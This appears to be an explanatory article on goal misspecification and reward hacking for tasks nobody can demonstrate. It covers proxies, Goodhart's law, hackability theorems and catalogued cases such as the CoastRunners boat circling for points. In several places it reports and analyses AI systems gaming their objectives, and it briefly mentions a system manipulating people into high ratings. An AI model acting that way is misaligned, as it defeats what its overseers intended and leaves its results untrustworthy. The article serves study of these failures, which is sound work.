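# Goal misspecification in tasks that cannot be demonstrated, and the examples used to argue for it

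## When is a task one that nobody can demonstrate?

Goal misspecification occurs when the signal that trains a machine learning system rewards something other than what the designer intended. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, often explain it with small cases from video games and simulators. In many of those cases, a person could have demonstrated the right behaviour, for example by steering a boat to the finish line in a racing game. But these researchers worry mostly about harder tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as running an economy or planning a city's transport for the coming decades.

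### Writing the goal down, showing it, judging attempts

Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside a system to improve some measure of success. The result is a policy, a learned rule that picks the system's next action based on what it has seen and done so far. In a kitchen robot, the policy turns the picture from a camera into a movement of the arm. The training signal is the feedback on how well the system is doing. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states that a system cannot learn a task without a training signal, and that the wrong signal may lead it to learn unintended and sometimes dangerous behaviour.

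Suppose the robot has to clean a table. Its designer can write the goal down as a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does or brings about. Training then adjusts the system to raise its score. One point for every crumb that leaves the camera's view would be a bad reward function, because the robot could earn every point by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give a more careful example, in which a robot must move a mug in reasonable time without breaking anything. They call this intended goal the ideal specification. The designer's formula is the design specification, which might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does in use. These three specifications seldom match.

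The designer can also show the robot what to do. A demonstration is a recording of a person or an expert program performing the intended behaviour. For example, someone might guide the robot's arm through a few wipes while the robot records. The designer can then train the robot to copy the recorded actions, or infer a reward function that would explain them.

A third option is to let the robot try the task and have a person judge its attempts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that in some settings people can compare two attempts more easily than they can score them. The judge doesn't need to know how to do the task, just as a diner can choose between two plates of scrambled eggs without knowing the recipe. In their experiments, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one.

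Nobody can watch the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice such a system may need. The researchers therefore trained a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements and then serves as the reward function. The gap between its scores for two clips gives the probability that a person will prefer one to the other, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game. With the reward model, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

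*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists several ways to give feedback besides demonstration, but some still require the person to know how to do the task. Someone who rates how promising a half-finished attempt looks must already have a fair idea of how to finish it well, so this rating requires nearly as much knowledge as a demonstration and much more than judging the finished outcome.

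### Where the training signal comes from

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by the source of their training signal. The signal is algorithmic if a program can check the result, such as who won a game of Go, or generate correct examples. It is human if a person can perform the task or judge how well a machine did it. For tasks "beyond human", they know of no clear method that yields a meaningful signal, even with people helping. They give an example of each category for two common kinds of training, supervised learning, where the system learns from correct answers, and reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for its actions.

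| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The original puts "well" in quotation marks because nobody has a formula for good driving, although plenty of people can do it and passengers notice bad driving. The right-hand column mixes two kinds of task. A long-term prediction will eventually have a correct answer, but too late to train on, whereas people may never agree on how good a transit system is. Elsewhere, the paper also includes in this class economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and guarding a large computer network.

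Which column a task falls in depends on what help the judge has. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei drew up the columns to propose a way of moving tasks out of the last one. In their method, iterated amplification, a person splits a large question into parts and hands these to copies of the system. Their experiments covered five puzzles with computable answers, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a graph. They used the transit system only as an illustration and trained nothing on it. The division is therefore a useful way to sort tasks, but it is not evidence of how many useful tasks fall in each column.

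Choosing between two designs for a city's public transit is a good illustration. Anyone making the choice would want to compare the designs' usefulness, cost and risks. Each of these raises further questions, including which groups of passengers a design serves badly, how often trains will fail, how much construction will disrupt the city, and what it will cost people to cover the last stretch to their door. Some answers are forecasts, and others are value judgements, such as how to weigh an expense today against a benefit decades away.

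A system could learn to imitate human judgements of transit designs, but these "may be very far from optimal", according to the paper's appendix. It could instead learn to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. It is therefore tempting to settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, such as passenger satisfaction next spring. The paper gives a similar example, in which users' reported satisfaction is the proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system trained hard on reported satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

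It is usually sensible to read "cannot be demonstrated" as meaning that there is no demonstration that anyone knows to be good enough. Designing a transit system fits this reading, even though cities do it all the time and their archives are full of plans that a machine could copy. Tasks with no demonstrations at all are rarer.

### Five reasons why a demonstration may be missing

The examples in the literature fall into roughly five groups that differ a good deal in how much a human judge can still do.

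The mildest obstacle is that the learner's body differs from ours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues mention robots with many moving parts and a very non-human shape. A person can't demonstrate how to walk in such a body but can see whether the robot walked, so the lack of a demonstration matters little. The same researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human comparisons.

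People can perform other tasks, but not at the level wanted. Rudner and Toner observe that designers often want machines to work in ways that humans cannot, because of speed, complexity, scale or safety. Paul Christiano, writing on the forum LessWrong, connects this with the difficulty of defining what a powerful system should do, since people want it to improve on human abilities and not just imitate them. The standard example comes from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that Leike and colleagues say no human would have recommended and that they say turned the game in its favour. A panel of masters scoring each move as it was played would presumably have given this one a low score. The rules of Go still determine who won, so a training signal can be sound if it is based on the result and not on individual moves.

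Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. Much of the hope placed in human judgement rests on this assumption. They give an exception for tasks where the output is only a yes or no, because a person who could not have answered the question cannot check the answer either. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which they say is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That seems plausible for a proof, but less obviously true of a forecast, where a fluent explanation can support a wrong number.

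Scale and delay are bigger obstacles, because they keep people from judging a task as well as from demonstrating it. One person cannot follow everything that happens on a large computer network, so they cannot tell whether the software guarding it did well or was merely lucky. The effects of economic policy appear in growth figures over several years. People can eventually judge such results, but far too slowly for training. In the clip experiments, contractors typically compared a pair in three to five seconds and got through several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task, whereas a transit network can be judged only about once a decade.

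Other tasks have no demonstration because nobody has yet done them. Advancing the scientific frontier is the general case, and proving an open mathematical conjecture is a clear example. There is no successful attempt to copy, but mathematicians can check a proposed proof line by line, and a program can check it if it is written in a formal language. The program's check can serve as a training signal, so a task that nobody has demonstrated is not necessarily hard to specify. A proposed theory whose predictions nobody can test for thirty years provides no such signal during that time.

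A task may also lack a formal definition of correct behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that ought to make life-and-death decisions ethically. According to the paper, it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without enumerating all the possible cases. People can still judge individual cases, but they will disagree, and there is no final score to show who was wrong. The lack of a definition alone does not rule out demonstrations, since driving instructors can demonstrate good driving without formally defining it. It becomes a problem when people disagree about which demonstrations are good. The question is then partly whose preferences should count, which Leike and colleagues explicitly leave outside their proposal.

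Transit planning has three of these problems at once. Human planners do it imperfectly, its effects are too large and too slow to observe in time, and residents disagree about what a good network is for. The delay is probably the worst of the three for training. If a city could see the effects of a plan within a week, imperfect planning and disagreement among residents would be much smaller obstacles.

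### Misspecification and misgeneralisation

A system trained with correct feedback can also learn an unintended goal and competently pursue it in new situations, which alignment researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In an invented example, a bus company trains a program to decide when each bus should leave a railway station. The company wants passengers from connecting trains to catch their bus.

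In one version, the company awards the program a point for every punctual departure. The program learns to send buses off on time while connecting passengers are still running to catch them, and it gets full points. This is misspecification because the signal itself rewarded the wrong thing.

The other version is a case of misgeneralisation. Inspectors count the passengers who catch their connection, and the points are correct every time. But throughout training the connecting train happens to stop at platform 2, so "hold the bus until platform 2 has emptied" scores exactly as well as "hold the bus until the connecting passengers are aboard". The program learns the first rule, which is simpler. When the railway moves the train to platform 5, the program still monitors platform 2 just as well, finds it empty and sends the bus away.

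The two faults differ in how the training signal would have scored the bad behaviour. Punctual empty buses earned points, but buses that left from an empty platform 2 while passengers hurried over from platform 5 would have lost points if this had happened in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that resembles the platform case. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained beside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative rewards, although it could observe those rewards. A better formula would fix the punctuality case, and more varied timetables during training would probably fix the platform case. Bengio and colleagues add that both faults can occur in the same system.

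Authors define misspecification differently, which matters when comparing their claims. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), it means essentially any problem with the feedback or other inputs used in training. Read literally, that could include the unvaried timetables too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits the cause to a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, but allows that either a user or a developer may have supplied that goal, so a badly worded request to a finished system would count. Bengio and colleagues include goals that are merely under-specified and open to several readings. Rudner and Toner apply the word to an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from the résumés of past hires and marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain", where the fault lay in the choice of examples.

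The meaning of "misgeneralisation" varies less. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit the term to reinforcement learning, while Shah and colleagues extend it to any learning system. Both groups exclude cases where a system is simply incompetent in unfamiliar surroundings, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralisation.

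The narrow sense of misspecification, a fault in what the signal rewards, is the more useful one for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, but it is also harder to apply to them. The bus company could tell its two failures apart because it trusted its inspectors' count. Suppose instead that a system learns from planners' ratings and designs a network that is half empty ten years later. Without a trusted measure of a good network, there may be no way to tell whether the planners rated the wrong things highly, or rated correctly and the system learned a habit that suited only the cities it trained on.

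## Why is the intended behaviour hard to write down for such tasks?

Nobody knows the steps for curing cancer, or for designing a transit system that will still serve a city well in 2060, so nobody can write them down the way a baker writes down a recipe. The designer of an AI system for such a task can only describe the result and leave the system to find a way to achieve it. The usual argument for why such goals are hard to specify starts from this limit and adds that any description of the result leaves out things the designer cares about, and that a system that optimises hard enough will sacrifice them.

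### Describing the outcome because nobody knows the steps

The instruction "bake a cake" leaves more to the cook than a recipe does, and a large scientific project leaves nearly everything open because its obstacles are new, varied and hard to foresee. A laboratory may discover that it lacks a skill it needs, or two sets of data may conflict, and each problem needs a different solution. The successful approaches have only their result in common. Anyone writing the instructions in advance would have to anticipate the obstacles, which would mean doing much of the research first.

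A designer might define success in cancer research as a treatment that removes every cancer cell from a patient and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. This definition describes the treatment quite well but leaves out how to find it. In its 2017 technical agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, imagined a system that cures cancer by stealing resources, kidnapping test subjects and spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes the passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

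A goal can be easy to specify even when nobody knows the steps to reach it. For an open conjecture, for example, the goal is a proof that a program can check. In transit planning, the designer can specify part of the process, such as by requiring the system to publish its cost estimates and respond to residents' objections. These rules exclude some bad plans, but many others would comply with all of them. To choose among the remaining plans, the designer still has to say what makes a transit network good.

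### What a wish leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) open *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and starves because his food does too. They read his wish as an incomplete account of what he wanted. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI preferred the example of the sorcerer's apprentice. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares thought this was fairly realistic for fictional AI, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things he cared about.

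Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, develops the idea further in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines someone in a wheelchair watching a building burn with their mother inside. They own an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens, by any physically possible route. The device can't process English, so its owner holds up a photograph to identify the mother and enters her distance from the centre of the building as the quantity to increase. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air, increasing that distance.

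Forbidding explosions doesn't help much, because the mother could still leave the building by falling from a second-storey window and breaking her neck. Yudkowsky argues that people never consider the plans they would rate as terrible, so they don't think to exclude them. The owner also wants the mother to be unburned and not traumatised, would accept the death of the family dog but would rather avoid it, and would not swap a stranger's life for hers. Each added condition covers one more of these judgements, and Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if it includes an entire human morality.

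A weak optimiser with a badly chosen goal will mostly do ordinary things, so the strength of the pump's bias matters as much as what the wish omits. In Yudkowsky's example of a coin toss, the pump's settings turn even odds into 99 to 1. Suppose that, without the pump, a firefighter is ten thousand times as likely to carry the mother out as the gas main is to explode. A 99-to-1 bias towards the explosion would still leave about a hundred rescues for every explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only when the bias exceeds ten thousand to one.

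These stories have invented endings. They illustrate what it would mean for a machine to satisfy a goal literally, but they are not evidence of how often trained systems do so. Two of them also involve tasks people can demonstrate, since anyone can fill a cauldron and a firefighter can carry someone out of a building.

### Why a longer specification doesn't settle it

Even a detailed specification can leave gaps, as lawyers and economists know from long experience with contracts, which also set out in advance what somebody else should do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on that experience in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They accept that it is natural to see misalignment as a design mistake, but find such mistakes the less interesting cases. Contracts usually have gaps even when competent people draft them, most often because a complete contract would be impossible or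 too expensive to write. A city can pay a bus company per kilometre driven, but it would struggle to write a clause requiring drivers to be patient with confused passengers. The parties may also leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to learn more later and plan to renegotiate.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think these reasons also apply to AI. In their view, perfect reward specification is routinely impossible, so researchers should assume, when designing systems, that a gap will remain between what the system maximises and what people want.

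*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) says that a contractor such as a bus company has interests of its own before it signs anything, whereas with an AI system the conflict of interests can come from the specification itself, because nobody can write the objective completely and correctly. Both papers call writing such an objective "impossible", which is a strong claim. The analogy with contracts makes the claim plausible for a transit system but doesn't prove it, and the claim is clearly false for a game of Go.

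### How optimisation sacrifices what the proxy omits

Goodhart's law, usually traced to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that optimising a proxy tends to produce perverse results. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. It also cites Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 list of four mechanisms behind the law. A small calculation shows that a limited budget is enough to produce the effect.

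Suppose a city has 10 units of money. It spends q on shortening journeys and the remaining s on making stations easier for older passengers to use. Both have diminishing returns, so the true value of a plan is √q + √s. The city measures only journey times, so its proxy is √q.

| q (measured) | s (unmeasured) | Proxy: √q | True value: √q + √s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
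| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Up to q = 5, the true value rises with the proxy, so anyone who checked the results during that time would have found that the proxy worked. At q = 5, the next unit of money is worth the same in either use. Beyond that point, every unit moved to faster journeys harms older passengers more than it benefits everyone else. By q = 8, the true value has fallen back to its starting level. The last unit, from 9 to 10, adds 0.16 to the proxy and reduces the true value by 0.84.

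Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result about trade-offs of this kind. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. They assume the following:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.
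- The attributes compete under a single constraint, so beyond some point the robot can't raise one without lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor.
- The robot optimises completely. It moves through feasible states until the proxy approaches the highest value it can take, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could still lower one of them a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

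The floor may be tolerable, as in the city's case, where s stops at zero and the true value stops at 3.16. The main theorem gives the conditions for something worse. Take any level of utility u, however low, and suppose that the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is always compact. Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worth less than u. Then completely optimising any incomplete proxy of this kind pushes the person's utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

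Because the set of states worth at least u is compact, one of those states has the highest proxy score. From that state the robot can lower an omitted attribute further and raise a proxy attribute, which gives a higher score. The best states according to the proxy must therefore be worth less than u. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to at least u.

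Roughly, diminishing returns make the set compact. The set is compact if values and costs add up across attributes, if the ratio of each attribute's marginal value to its marginal cost never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, and if the marginal cost always stays above some positive amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only two of the four in the system's objective. Whichever two they choose, overall utility rises at first and eventually falls below where it started.

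The argument depends heavily on the assumption of complete optimisation. Real systems stop short of that, as the city could at q = 5. The trade-off also begins only at the limit of what is feasible, and a badly run bus network may be far from that limit and able to improve in every respect at once. The theorem therefore supports a warning about very powerful optimisers better than a prediction about any particular system.

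Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute at its present level, a suitable proxy can only improve things, but the robot then has to protect many attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals to cover whatever currently has the greatest marginal value relative to its cost. This guarantees improvement as long as those values still differ between attributes, the robot wastes nothing, and it doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. In the example, the city would stop favouring faster journeys at q = 5. But someone has to check s to know when to stop, and in transit planning those results arrive late.

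### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues ask a narrower question, which lets them assume less about the world. They want to know whether a proxy and the true reward ever rank two policies in opposite orders. They consider environments with finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. The reward depends only on the current state and action. The value J(π) of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

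J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable. A tie under one of them does no harm.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although two clean rooms are worth more than one. Roughly, it is safe to leave things out of the proxy if together they are worth no more than the least valuable thing included.

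This works only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the safe proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else scores an average of 0.1 on that proxy, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen, but every day, scores 0 and is worth ten times as much.

The theorem extends this to any set of policies that contains an open set. Any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set are equivalent on it. In an open set, any small enough change to a policy's probabilities gives another policy in the set. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order, as when one is double the other. A proxy equivalent to the true reward is therefore safe, but it is not a simplification, because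 it must rank every pair of policies correctly.

A policy's value depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions discounted at the same rate as later rewards. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which value increases fastest. If the true reward increases to the north and the proxy to the north-east, a small step to the west-north-west gains a little on the true reward and loses a little on the proxy, and a step the other way does the reverse. When the set of achievable action frequencies has volume, both steps are available from any point inside it. Two reward functions avoid this conflict only if they point in exactly the same direction.

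Restricting the policies helps less than one might hope. The designer might care only about policies within some margin of the best, or only about policies that are almost deterministic, but both sets still have volume, so the theorem applies to them. It doesn't apply to finite sets, such as the set of all fully deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set and any true reward, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' discounted visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The result is of limited use to the designer of a transit system, because the proof constructs the safe proxy from the true reward function, which the designer doesn't have.

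*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the analysis to errors in a model of the environment. This matters for transit planning, where a system would have to train largely in a simulator because nobody can build hundreds of real networks for practice. On policy sets with volume, an imperfect simulator will generally reverse the order of some pair of policies even if the reward is correct. A finite set of policies does not guarantee safety in this setting.

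A system trained on an imperfect proxy will not necessarily misbehave. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach them. A reward for washing dishes would count as hackable, for example, because a robot could in principle solve climate change and earn nothing for it. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

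*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which is closer to what most people mean by hacking. Given a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the city's original split of 2 and 8, spending everything on faster journeys is also hacking under this definition, because its true reward is 3.16 and the original split's is 4.24, but stopping at q = 5 is not.

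### Do language models already understand what people want?

So far the designer has had to write the goal down. Barnett argues that language models have made this much easier than MIRI's researchers expected. His argument concerns value identification, their term for the problem of producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. In 2016 Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when they worded it badly. Barnett infers that people will soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the function. He didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

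Barnett thinks the complexity of human values means that a machine has to learn them, because nobody can program them by hand, but that it reveals little else about how hard alignment is. His standard for an adequate solution to value identification is a function about as good as human judgement, and he doesn't think the problem is completely solved. He also doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or accuse MIRI of having predicted that AI systems would fail to understand them.

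Yudkowsky replied in a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024. He denies that the essay was ever about what a superintelligent machine could understand or predict, and says the complexity of human values matters because those values have to get into the machine's goals. MIRI's 2017 agenda makes the same distinction with an analogy. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

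Suppose the city trains a language model to design networks and rewards it for passenger numbers. Asked about a quiet line to an outlying village, the model may explain very well why closing it would be bad for the people who live there. But if closing the line frees buses for busier routes, the model is still rewarded for closing it. Barnett would presumably answer that the city should use the model's judgement as the reward. That would be better than counting passengers, and much more practical than telephoning a planner about every draft. But training would then optimise for the judgement itself, and Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the score from a learned reward model kept rising while true performance collapsed.

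To make his case for such tasks, Barnett would have to show that a model's judgements stay accurate for plans unlike any people have assessed, including plans that a strong optimiser selected because they scored well. Sensible answers to ordinary ethical questions don't show this. He would also have to show that human-level judgement is good enough for the task.

Barnett grants that understanding and wanting are logically separate, so MIRI's side has to show more than that. It would need cases where a system judges an outcome correctly when asked, is trained with rewards based on those correct judgements, and still pursues something else. It should also say what behaviour would count as evidence that a system wants the right thing, since otherwise no amount of good behaviour could help answer the question.

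Barnett's standard, a function that judges outcomes as well as humans do, suits the cauldron and the burning building, where almost anyone can recognise a good result. In transit planning, such a function would be no better than the city's planners at judging which network will serve people well in thirty years.

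## What do the catalogues of specification gaming record?

The catalogues record real failures, unlike the stories of the enchanted broom and the Outcome Pump. These failures are cases of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its literal objective without producing the outcome its designer wanted. Most come from video games, simulated robots and evolutionary programs.

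### How people collected the cases

Researchers tend to fix a bug that spoils an experiment and then move on, so for decades stories about such bugs spread mainly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects them from one field. In digital evolution, a program makes many slightly different copies of a design, scores them with a fitness function, which does the same job as a reward function, and breeds the next generation from the best. The organisers wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some concern fitness functions that measured the wrong thing, or bugs that the evolving designs exploited. Others don't involve gaming, such as solutions that were better than the experimenters expected.

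Alignment researchers more often cite a list by Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) merged several lists, including the one by Lehman and colleagues, and invited readers to submit more cases through a form. She conceded that the category is somewhat vague but wanted behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

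*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports that the list had around 60 examples by April 2020. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, the newest from 2021. Fourteen cite Lehman and colleagues, and ten at least partly credit the writer Gwern Branwen, who kept one of the earlier lists. The master list may have grown since. People still use it, and posts on LessWrong linked to Krakovna's announcement as recently as July 2026.

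Not every entry meets her standard. In one, computer-controlled ships in the game Elite Dangerous began firing extremely powerful weapons, apparently because a networking fault had merged the properties of different weapons. The entry gives no sign that any system had optimised for this. Another entry describes a trained agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, but notes that this may be an intended feature. The figure of 62 therefore overstates the number of clear hacks.

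### Rewards for progress

Krakovna and colleagues sort the cases by cause, starting with rewards for partial progress. If success is rare, a system rewarded only at the end may never receive a reward to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping.

The catalogues include the boat race in the game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei first reported in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for moving along the course. OpenAI had added the game to an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the trained agent found an isolated lagoon, where it steered the boat in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each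 time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent's average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

Retellings have altered the story slightly. OpenAI used the game's own score as the whole reward, but Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the targets, which could suggest that OpenAI had added one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the boat circled "checkpoints". Checkpoints normally mark progress around a course, but the three targets in the lagoon marked none. OpenAI's mistake was to borrow a scoring system that works for people because they mostly want to win the race anyway.

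A designer can reward progress without this side effect. Suppose a function Φ gives each state s a number, its potential, such as how far the boat has travelled along the course. For each move from a state s to the next state s′, the designer adds the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Over three steps, the added rewards come to

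[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

All the potentials in between cancel. As the run gets longer, the power of γ in front of the last potential shrinks towards zero, so if the potentials stay within fixed limits, the total tends to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the boat started. The shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The same is true of a race that can end if the designer sets the potential of the finished state to zero.

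No choice of Φ could produce the points in CoastRunners. If two boats started in the same place and circled the lagoon forever, one through the targets and the other just wide of them, potential-based rewards would give both a discounted total of −Φ(s₀). In the game, the boat that misses the targets earns nothing, while the other earns points for three targets on every lap. If each target is worth one point, a lap takes ten steps, the points arrive at the end of the lap and γ is 0.99, the second boat's discounted total is about 28 points. Circling then scores higher than any finishing run with a discounted total below 28.

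Potential-based shaping alone would not have stopped OpenAI's boat from circling. It preserves the best policy under the original reward, which was the score, and circling already scored higher than finishing the race. Someone would first have had to add a reward for finishing.

Krakovna's list includes two older cases with a similar fault. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. A potential-based reward would have subtracted as the bicycle moved away what it had added as the bicycle approached. In the other, a soccer robot received a reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it as fast as possible. The list's source for this case is a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, which is also the origin of the condition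 on F.

### Outcomes with something missing

Designers can also give an incomplete description of the result they want. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They report that the arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block, so it turned the block upside down. They suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

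The original report gives a different account of the error. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for a finished stack. In the published version, a brick counts as grasped once it is at least 3 cm above the table. While designing this reward, the researchers had at one point measured the height from the wrong place on the brick, so the arm could collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick.

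The final objective, two stacked bricks, was therefore sound, and the fault was in a shaping reward. The case falls under two of the causes, since the researchers had described an intermediate step incompletely. Popov and colleagues mention two other failures from the same work. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

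Retellings usually leave out that the researchers solved the task. Their finished policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. They also trained the arm without shaping, using only the reward for the finished stack, by starting each practice attempt at a random point along a successful run. But those runs came from a controller that could already do the task. The researchers suggested a human demonstrator as an alternative, but neither source is available for a task that nobody can demonstrate.

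Krakovna's list also includes Peter Krcah's attempt to breed simulated creatures that jump, which shows how a repaired objective can fail again. According to Lehman and colleagues, Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well without moving. He then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a tower standing still would score nothing.

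Some creatures then scored almost ten times as well as before. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, and at the start of the test they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first. As they somersaulted, the foot swung high into the air. The list describes only this second measure, so readers don't learn that it was meant to fix an earlier one. Krcah had excluded the bad solution he had seen, much as the owner of the Outcome Pump might forbid explosions, but a different one appeared.

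In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would walk or move like snakes. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep up their speed. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began, so that falling from its starting position no longer added to its score.

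### Assumptions about the simulator

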